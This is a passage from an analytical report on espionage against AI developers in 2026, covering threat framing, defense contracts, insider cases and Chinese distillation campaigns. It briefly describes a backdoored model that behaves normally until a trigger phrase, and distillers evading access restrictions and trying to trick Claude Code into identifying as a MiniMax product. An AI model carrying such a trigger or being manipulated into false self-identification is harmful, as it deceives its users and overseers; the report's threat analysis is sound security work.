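Chen's article is a securitizing move as well. It listed six risks from AI, beginning with the risk to China's political, institutional and ideological security. Chen was the country's top intelligence official, and his likely audience was the officials who regulate the internet. Exceptional measures are harder to find. The regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework a day later, but the framework is guidance, not law. The article was also partly propaganda, since it criticized foreign export controls and closed-source AI and presented China as an open alternative for poorer countries.

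His ministry conducts most of China's cyber espionage abroad. The article is therefore unusually direct evidence for one step between a developer's success and an attack, because it shows that the head of a capable foreign intelligence service knew two models by name and considered them strategically important. It does not show that he ordered anyone to steal them, and he might have named them simply to get more money for defense.

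The article also does not show which public signal influenced Chen. By September, he could have read Anthropic's announcement, Warner's testimony, the export order and months of news reports. His own service may have told him more.

### Announcing a discovery while withholding it

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They wanted to warn the public without revealing the details, so they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

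The warning had already become public in stages. That Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical and which the companies later said was unrelated. On Wednesday, NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography), citing disclosures from AI companies. It called the combined danger from these discoveries and quantum computing a "significant threat". The same day, it and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

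*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the messages confused even security experts. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people.

A foreign intelligence service could still learn a lot from the companies' warning. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update can't fix them. The companies said that the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are safe from these particular weaknesses. Those standards mainly replace older public-key methods, which computers use to agree on secret keys and sign documents, so a reader can reasonably guess that the weaknesses are in those methods. The companies also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so is expensive, which suggests that they believed their own warning.

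The most useful fact for a rival may be that a weakness exists. Suppose a state would gain 1,000 from breaking a certain method, a search costs 100, and the search has a 50% chance of success if there is a weakness. If the state's mathematicians think there is a 5% chance that one exists, the expected gain is only 25, which is less than the search costs, so they do not search. Once they are sure one exists, the expected gain rises to 500. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that a third team with a similar model could do so.

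The announcement could also have increased the incentive to steal the findings. A mathematical method might fit into a few pages, which a spy could copy or an employee could explain in conversation. It could stay useful longer than a stolen model because, as the NSA pointed out, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Replacing the encryption protects future messages but not those already copied.

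The companies probably still had to say something, because thousands of organizations have to replace their encryption and many would have put it off without a good reason. The companies withheld the details an attacker would need and gave defenders a date to plan around. They also argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

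### Whether framing causes targeting

If spies attack a developer more often after officials call its model a national security matter, the cause may be the model's capability rather than the officials' language. Spies have more reason to steal a more capable model, and officials are also more likely to describe it in those terms. These causes are hard to separate in the Mythos case because the capability, the alarming language and the restrictions all arrived within about ten weeks.

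Chinese interest in AI long predates the Mythos announcement. China made AI a national priority in 2017, and Anthropic had already accused three Chinese laboratories of copying from its earlier models. If a China-linked group did gain access to Mythos before the export order, the order can't have prompted this, though the April announcement might have. Chen named GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the export order did not cover, so a model did not need exceptional treatment by the US government to get his attention.

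Attacks can also lead to national-security framing. If the White House acted partly because of Chinese access, then a successful intrusion helped cause the order. An outsider who saw only that the alarming language and the intrusions occurred together might mistake which caused which.

Exceptional measures probably have more effect than words because they change what a rival can get legally. While the June order was in force, foreign companies could not buy access to Fable 5. Even allied governments drew lessons from this. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A government that reaches this conclusion will usually invest in its own developers or turn to open-weight models, but one with a strong intelligence service and weak developers could also turn to theft.

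Public claims about AI capabilities may increase attacker interest most when they influence political leaders. Years of detailed reports moved Stalin less than the bombing of Hiroshima did, although the bombing demonstrated a capability rather than just claiming one. A senator's remark about classified systems is much weaker evidence, but it also reaches political leaders. It could persuade them to give a developer higher priority as a target after their technical staff had failed to do so.

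A better test would use periods when the framing changed while the capability stayed the same. The 18 days of the export order are a good candidate because only the safeguards on Anthropic's models changed in that time. A researcher could compare serious attacks on Anthropic before and after the order with attacks on other developers over the same period. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the developers would have to supply the data. Any effect would also be slow to appear, because a standard state operation can take a year.

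For now, capability looks like the main cause of attacker interest. National-security framing probably adds to that interest by alerting leaders and cutting off legal access, but the evidence does not show how much.

### Openness, restraint and what silence could hide

Openness benefits public safety. Defenders cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard of, and many work outside the small group that a developer could warn privately. The repairs to OpenBSD and FFmpeg protect people who have never used Claude. Customers also need to know about a model's dangerous abilities before they connect it to their systems.

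Public claims also help legislators do their work. In early June, Senator Elizabeth Warren used the coming release of Mythos-class models to press the Treasury secretary on American banks' defenses (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector*, 2026). Warner's testimony, though flawed, revealed to the public that intelligence agencies were testing a commercial model on secret networks. Had this stayed secret, nobody outside the developer and the agencies could have asked whether the tests were safe or the rules good enough.

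The case for restraint is strongest when a detail helps a thief more than a defender. System administrators needed to know that Mythos could find old flaws in common software, but not Senator Warner's estimate of how many classified systems it had broken into. He could have argued for mandatory testing without that estimate. A company can likewise warn about a danger without adding that its country must stay ahead of all others. Defenders can't act on that statement, and it confirms to foreign officials that the company wants to keep their countries behind.

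Developers can be restrained in what they say publicly about their models and still be open with the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the June order could discourage that openness. This would be bad for security, because the government may know of foreign threats that a company cannot see.

Staying silent about a model's capabilities would conceal less than developers might hope, because anyone who buys access can test a released model, and even an unreleased one leaves traces. Thousands of repairs to major operating systems would have attracted attention in 2026 even if Anthropic had not explained them. More than 50 organizations and several government agencies also knew about the model. Speculation that AI could break encryption had already peaked before the December statement, with rumors that models were close to solving P versus NP, an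 open problem about whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find.

A developer can reveal a breakthrough by ceasing to publish, just as missing physics articles led Flyorov to infer a secret bomb program. Suppose developers stop publishing on a subject 60% of the time after a breakthrough, but only 10% of the time otherwise. An analyst who thought a breakthrough was 20% likely should raise that estimate to 60% when the articles stop. If developers were equally likely to go silent in either case, the analyst would learn nothing from the silence. To hide its best results, a developer therefore has to keep quiet about many ordinary ones too, which is difficult for a company that needs customers, investors and recruits.

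Keeping a model secret from rivals for three months can still help its developer a good deal, because most of the benefit from stealing a model comes early. The developer could also use that time to strengthen its defenses and warn the people who have to repair their software. If the defense effort in the earlier example rose from 100 to 300 before the announcement, the chance of theft afterward would be 34% instead of 62%, only a little higher than before anyone had heard of the model.

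## Defense contracts and government partnerships

A foreign official who distrusts a developer's claims about its models can look at what the developer's government buys. In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In November 2024, Anthropic had already arranged to offer its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies through Amazon and the software company Palantir, including on classified systems.

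Government work can make a developer a more attractive target. It signals to foreign officials that the technology is valuable, and it gives the developer information about its government customers that is worth stealing. Spies may also hope to reach those customers' systems through the developer. In a war, the enemy may treat the company and its employees as part of the war effort and try to harm them, even if the enemy has no use for the model.

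### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating their contract in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to cut ties with Anthropic and to make its suppliers do the same, and top officials called the company a "supply chain risk".

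The military kept using Anthropic's models. Maven, Palantir's targeting system, reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran that began on February 28. In April, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security, two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. One of them said that use of the model was spreading within the department.

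Foreign governments probably learned little from the 2025 agreements, because the Pentagon set the same spending ceiling for four companies and could spend much less than that. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is more informative, because an agency that uses a product its own department is trying to ban must think the product is hard to replace. The dispute also made public which uses the two sides disagreed about, information that normally stays private in contract negotiations.

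### Customers' secrets and systems

The questions intelligence analysts ask a model could be very useful to a foreign spy agency. Repeated questions about one port or missile may reveal what a government is watching and what it doesn't yet know. The agency would also benefit from knowing which offices use the model, on which networks, and what custom features they have asked for.

A developer may hold less of this information than expected, because prompts on a classified network normally stay with the government. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike that hit a school in Iran. If he did not know, a hacker in the company's ordinary network would probably not have found out either.

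Engineers who support classified customers know more, and their security clearances make them targets. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* that American authorities seized several websites with alleged links to China. Prosecutors said that fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. A developer's cleared employees could receive similar offers.

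An attacker could also use the developer to reach the government. Someone who controlled the computers where a developer prepares its models could alter one before delivery, perhaps so that it behaved normally until it met a particular phrase. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, partly addresses this by directing agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule seems aimed mainly at vendors who object to how the military uses their models, but it would also hinder a spy who had broken into a vendor. It does less against tampering before delivery, which agencies would have to catch in testing.

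A classified deployment also creates another copy of the weights. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the commercial copy and an independent 1% chance of stealing the classified one, the chance of losing at least one is just under 6%. The extra copy adds little risk as long as the government guards it well.

### The surveillance of Palantir employees

A criminal case that has not yet gone to trial is the best recent evidence that military work can endanger a company's staff. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges on November 18 against Igor D'iu, who allegedly entered the United States illegally that summer to gather information about employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defense company. An FBI official said that the Russian government had recruited, directed and paid him. The local US attorney said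 the operation targeted the company because it was helping Ukraine.

Prosecutors did not name the company, but Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, identifies it as Palantir. The indictment describes a large public company whose software Ukraine uses. D'iu allegedly photographed laptop screens at two cafés near Palantir's offices in Palo Alto and followed one employee by car for nearly 30 miles, until she sought help from a police patrol.

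According to court papers described by Miller (2026) in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*, the accused Russian's handlers allegedly gave him instructions over Telegram and told him to place his own laptop near the company so that they could operate it remotely and collect information from nearby networks and employees. Durns (2026) adds in an opinion article, *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, that the FBI found $18,000 in cash and a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses.

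The photographs of screens could help someone steal information, and the notes on weaknesses could help someone recruit an employee. A person planning violence would also need the home addresses. D'iu has been charged with stalking but not with planning an attack. Two months earlier, however, American prosecutors had charged members of a Russian network with plotting attacks in several countries, including the United States (Lucas, 2026, *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US*).

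Palantir does not train frontier models, so a wish to steal model weights can't explain the alleged operation. The handlers allegedly told D'iu that the company supplied weapons used against Russia and that he was working for "the Motherland". This motive is plausible but not certain, because they might have said the same thing to motivate a recruit whatever they really wanted.

The alleged operation was also cheap. A state may have too few elite hackers to attack many companies at OC5, but it can still pay people to follow their employees. An AI developer whose models help one side in a war may therefore need to protect its employees' homes, even against a state that could never run the developer's models.

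### How the government counts attempts to spy on contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees companies that the US government has cleared to handle classified information. These companies must report suspicious contacts, such as an unexpected offer of paid consulting. DCSA analysts decide which reports probably describe foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology.

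DCSA identified about 2,900 such incidents in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Suspicious-contact reports fell by nearly a third over the same period. DCSA officials have also described the yearly totals differently. DVIDS, the American military's media service, quoted figures from the agency's director, David Cattler, while Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* quoted another official, Redding.

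| Source of the count | Reports received | Reports judged serious or credible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA's previous annual report | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 | 8% |
| Cattler | Over 32,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 9–13% |
| Redding | 30,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 13–17% |
| DCSA's report for fiscal 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 | 13% |

The number of incidents depends heavily on how strictly analysts classify reports. If the share classified as incidents had stayed at 8.4%, the 22,000 reports for fiscal 2025 would have produced about 1,860 incidents, and DCSA would have announced a fall of nearly a third instead of a small rise. The share may have risen because employees filed fewer trivial reports, analysts became less strict, or more of the contacts really were dangerous.

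The number of reported approaches also depends on how often employees report them. DCSA has started a campaign called "Your Work is Their Target", which urges employees to file more reports. Suppose spies make 10,000 approaches a year and employees report 20% of them. If the campaign raises that to 30%, the number of reports rises from 2,000 to 3,000 without any increase in spying.

DCSA's breakdown by method may be more useful to a developer than its totals. Exploiting experts, for example through paid consultations, accounted for 21%, and exploiting business relationships for 16%. But the figures cover cleared contractors and universities of every kind, and the most sought-after technologies included aeronautic systems and software. The figures also can't show whether a contract attracts spies, because nobody collects comparable reports from companies without clearances. A developer that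 wins its first classified contract may enter the statistics just because it has started reporting.

### What a developer gains

Government agencies know things about foreign spies that no company can find out alone, and defense work gives a developer access to some of that knowledge. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center runs a voluntary program in which contractors exchange information about cyber threats. The center was looking for new members in May 2026 after briefly pausing admissions (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

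Under NSPM-11, a developer can get security help from the government without a contract. The memorandum gave several agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage mock attacks on AI systems and strengthen the security of data centers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* stresses that these partnerships are voluntary.

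Help with vetting may be the most valuable part of the offer, because better software does little to stop spies from recruiting employees. A company can check an applicant's degrees and former employers, but only the government can check whether they have met a known foreign intelligence officer.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cyber defense agency CISA issued a warning to all developers by publicly describing Chinese distillation of American models as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). A private briefing can also name the accounts or methods that attackers are using against one company.

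Classified work also requires background checks, approved facilities and government inspections. DCSA plans to check for foreign ownership, control or influence in all Pentagon contracts worth more than $5 million, a threshold far below the ceiling of the 2025 agreements. These rules protect the government's secrets, but they don't require a developer to protect the weights on its commercial servers to the same standard. A company that has already built one secure facility may find it easier to build another, though.

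Enforcement is also patchy. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that DCSA carries out less than 40% of its required inspections. In fiscal 2025, DCSA conducted over 4,600 security reviews and recorded more than 800 violations. The government therefore doesn't know whether many contractors are following the rules this year.

A developer can also lose government support in a political dispute. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says observers largely saw this rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year for reasons that include threat intelligence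 sharing, evidently because the White House saw that dropping a supplier could interrupt it.

### Counterintelligence outside the defense industry

Several former officials told Congress in 2026 that the government is slow to protect important companies that aren't traditional defense contractors. Feith testified to the House Intelligence Committee, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that during the Cold War much of the most sensitive American technology was in government laboratories and a fairly small defense industry. Private companies now hold a very large share of it, and Feith argued that counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies) has to extend to them.

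Feith proposed a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which a company's technology becomes important enough for Chinese intelligence to want it. A startup may cross it within months, when a prototype suddenly works. The government has no systematic way to notice this, and often learns that a company matters only after the company wins a defense contract or discovers an intruder.

A contract can protect a company by bringing it to the US government's attention, but it may also attract the Chinese government's. Feith proposes that companies above the threshold get threat intelligence, a named government contact and voluntary security assessments whether or not they have a contract. Stricter duties would apply only to companies that receive classified information or do sensitive work.

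Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports similar complaints from other witnesses at a July 21 hearing. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. The White House has ordered agencies to help protect AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its orders on quantum technology.

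These witnesses judged that counterintelligence had fallen behind, but none of them measured by how much. Their account still fits DCSA's statistics, which cover contractors in detail but leave out every AI company without a clearance.

The Trump administration has also disbanded one of the bodies that pursued technology thieves, six people told *The New York Times*, according to IANS. The Justice and Commerce Departments created the body, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, in early 2023. Its first five cases included one over the theft of self-driving car technology from Apple and another involving a Chinese network accused of trying to supply Iran with material for missiles. By the end of 2024, the force had brought 25 criminal cases.

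A White House official responded that the administration had taken enforcement and counterintelligence actions to protect American technology. In November 2026 the Justice Department also announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals, rather than its theft. Prosecutors can still bring theft cases without the strike force, just as the D'iu indictment shows they can still bring foreign-agent cases. The main loss may be expertise and coordination. If thieves expect fewer prosecutions, they also have less to fear from exposure.

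### Would spies attack a leading developer anyway?

There is good evidence that a leading developer's models are reason enough to attack it, with or without defense contracts, at least when the aim is theft. The engineer Linwei Ding stole secrets about Google's AI supercomputers from the company. The Justice Department said that the secrets gave Ding and Chinese companies an unfair competitive advantage, and did not mention defense work.

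Anthropic's experience in 2026 also supports the objection. The Pentagon moved to cut the company off in February, but China's intelligence chief still named Mythos in his warning about cyber threats in September. The public break with the military had not made Anthropic's technology look unimportant, though the NSA's reported use of Mythos means the break was never complete.

The contest model suggests that a contract's effect depends on what the company already has. Suppose a contract adds 100 to the company's value as a target, in customer secrets and access to government systems. Suppose also that the security that comes with the contract might raise the company's defense effort from 10 to 30.

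| Value without a contract | Chance of theft without a contract | With a contract, defense still 10 | With a contract, defense raised to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 69% | 47% |
| 40 | 50% | 73% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a defense contract affects companies differently. A company with little else worth stealing becomes a target when it takes the contract, and the extra security doesn't make up for that. A leading developer already attracts the attackers, so the contract adds almost no danger and the extra security reduces the existing danger, but only if that security also covers the developer's model weights. The rules for classified work do not guarantee that it will.

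The table covers only theft. The motive for sabotage depends on what a company does for the attacker's enemy, so a leading developer without military customers would give Russia less reason to follow its employees home. Ending a military contract may not remove that danger quickly, because the attacker may not know or believe that the company has stopped helping, especially if the military still uses its models through another supplier.

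The Pentagon chose four of the leading American developers in 2025, and spies would have favored the same companies even without the contracts. Comparing developers with and without contracts therefore would not show whether contracts attract attackers, even if every developer published the attacks it had detected. A fairer comparison would follow one developer before and after it gained or lost a contract, while the quality of its models relative to its rivals' stayed about the same. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon does not allow this comparison because Mythos arrived two months later.

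## Espionage against AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers rarely disclose the attacks they detect, so the public record consists mostly of criminal cases, leaks to the press, and accusations by companies and governments. That record has grown quickly since 2023, but the best-documented cases involve employees or the bulk copying of models' answers, and no one has proved that a foreign state ordered the theft in any of them.

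| Target and date | Accused | Material taken | State link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Over 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | Judge found the evidence insufficient |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | An unidentified hacker | Details from staff discussions | None known |
| American models, since late 2024 | Six Chinese companies | Billions of tokens of output | US agencies think the Chinese government "likely" knew |
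| OpenAI conference room, 2026 | An OpenAI engineer | Possibly recordings of meetings | None charged |

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded the documents to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described the chips and network cards in Google's AI supercomputers and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They did not include a trained model's weights. A thief would still have had to design, buy and assemble an enormous amount of hardware to use the documents.

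While he was copying the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could copy Google's designs and adapt them to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned.

Prosecutors argued that Ding had also meant to help the Chinese state. He had cited China's AI policies in presentations to investors and applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to international standards. Prosecutors also said he intended to work with two state-controlled entities on a supercomputer and custom chips. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related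 economic espionage.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

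The timing also weakened the prosecution's case. Ding had uploaded the documents by April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies dated from that September and October. Prosecutors relied on the December download to connect the uploads to that evidence. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria told them that they had never linked Ding's intent to work with state bodies to the theft.

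The evidence points less to a spy sent by a state than to an engineer who saw that China's AI policy would make investors and officials keen to pay for what he could copy. The acquittal doesn't prove that no official was interested in the documents. Still, the case suggests that an AI developer's strategic value can increase the danger from its own staff even without orders from an intelligence service.

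Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The theft counts alone carried up to ten years each. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

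In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four entities in the MiraclePlus group, which invests in Chinese startups. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government therefore did not have to show that the Chinese state was involved.

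### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the company's executive conference room in San Francisco. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the criminal complaint against an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in that room.

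OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been in place since about September 28. Before then, the engineer had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. Someone had allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. On October 5, he allegedly entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in his unattended bag, along with his wallet and identity card.

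FBI agents arrested him on October 9, and he has made his first appearance in federal court. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign state, and his nationality is not evidence that he did. If the allegations are true, he might have been working for a competitor, an investor or just himself.

OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The company used the room to discuss research, products and dealings with governments, so a recorder there would be better suited to collecting algorithmic insights and plans than weights. Such a device costs very little, and strong protection for the computers that hold the weights would not stop it.

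### The break-in at OpenAI's forum

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

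OpenAI has not published the evidence for that belief, so outsiders can't judge it. The newspaper learned of the break-in more than a year later from people who knew about it. Without them, the public record for 2023 would include no intrusion at OpenAI.

Security firms such as CrowdStrike publish yearly figures for China-linked intrusions in the technology sector, but these are a weak guide to the danger facing AI developers because the sector includes thousands of software, hardware and service companies. It also matters whether a percentage measures growth or a share of the total. If China-linked intrusions rise from 40 to 60 while all intrusions rise from 100 to 200, the China-linked ones grow by 50%, but their share falls from 40% to 30%.

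### Copying models through their answers

Most of the accusations in 2026 concerned distillation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Google also reported attempts to extract abilities from Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and said it had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly.

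Anthropic, which gave the most detailed figures, traced 16 million exchanges to three Chinese developers: more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is some of the best public evidence that a copier's interest follows the quality of the model, though MiniMax is a company, not an intelligence service.

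Such a campaign can be cheap for a large developer. If the average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic has charged for the output of its mid-range models, they would cost $240,000, plus the cost of the questions. The data could still be very useful. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that about 800,000 examples were enough to pass some of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models.

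US officials then took up the accusations:

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| April 23 | White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation |
| Soon afterward | A State Department cable names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable |
| September 8 | The NSA, CISA and the FBI name six companies |

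The April memo promised that the government would share information with American developers and help them coordinate. It appeared a few weeks before President Trump was due to visit Beijing (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), so the White House may have timed it partly for diplomatic reasons. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs.

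### The September advisory

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, lists the models that each company allegedly copied from. According to the agencies, the campaigns totaled billions of tokens over millions of exchanges.

| Company | Period | Some of the models on the list |
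|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Code |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 |

The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If an American developer blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies checked the quality of the answers to detect whether an American developer was deliberately making them worse.

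One aim was to extract chains of thought, the steps a model writes out while working on a problem. These are better training material than final answers alone, because a weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. MiniMax also allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work and tried to trick the tool into identifying as a MiniMax product.

Some of the advisory's dates are unreliable. The agencies said DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used the newer models to train later versions of V3, but not within the stated period. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released with open weights for anyone to use.

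The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, which is hard to reconcile with the number of tokens they said was copied. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. The claim is more plausible for the later stages of training, when developers use much less data and its quality matters more.

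If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, as alleged, it had only a few weeks to collect and use them. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 on June 9 but withdrew it for most of the rest of the month, and K3 came out in July. Moonshot would have moved very quickly to the strongest model on general sale, but the answers could have shaped only the end of K3's training.

The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. In American intelligence assessments, "likely" usually means a probability of 55% to 80%. Saying the government was aware of the campaigns is also a much weaker claim than saying it directed them, since a government can know that its companies are breaking a foreign competitor's rules and not intervene.

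### The replies, and why distillation is not weight theft

China's embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in 2025, when it told reviewers of its R1 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained AI-written text. DeepSeek's answer does not address the later campaigns or the other five companies.

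Defenders of the Chinese companies can also point out that distillation is a standard technique, which the US agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. The agencies object that the companies evaded bans and broke the terms of service to copy a competitor's product. That objection is reasonable if the account data are sound, but the developers hold those data and have published only summaries, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

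Distillation imitates a model only partially, whereas stolen weights include abilities the thief never thought to test. Kratsios conceded that foreign companies cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The developer also keeps some control during distillation because it can close accounts or change the outputs they receive.

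The agencies recommended doing both. But their advice to subtly worsen answers to suspected distillers could hurt ordinary customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 91% of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers, who might rely on the worse answers without knowing it.

A long list of distillation campaigns shows that several well-funded companies want what the models can do and are willing to break rules to get it. It is not evidence that a developer's weights are badly protected, because distillers copy a model through the same service that paying customers use. SL4 or SL5 protection for the weights would do little against distillation.

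### No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights as of December 2025. A year later, there was still no publicly confirmed case. Ding took documents, the hacker who breached OpenAI took forum discussions, and the Chinese companies collected models' answers. The suspected China-linked access to Mythos, which remains unconfirmed, involved use of the model rather than theft of its weights.

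Some model weights have leaked without a break-in because the developer had already given the files to outsiders. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model.

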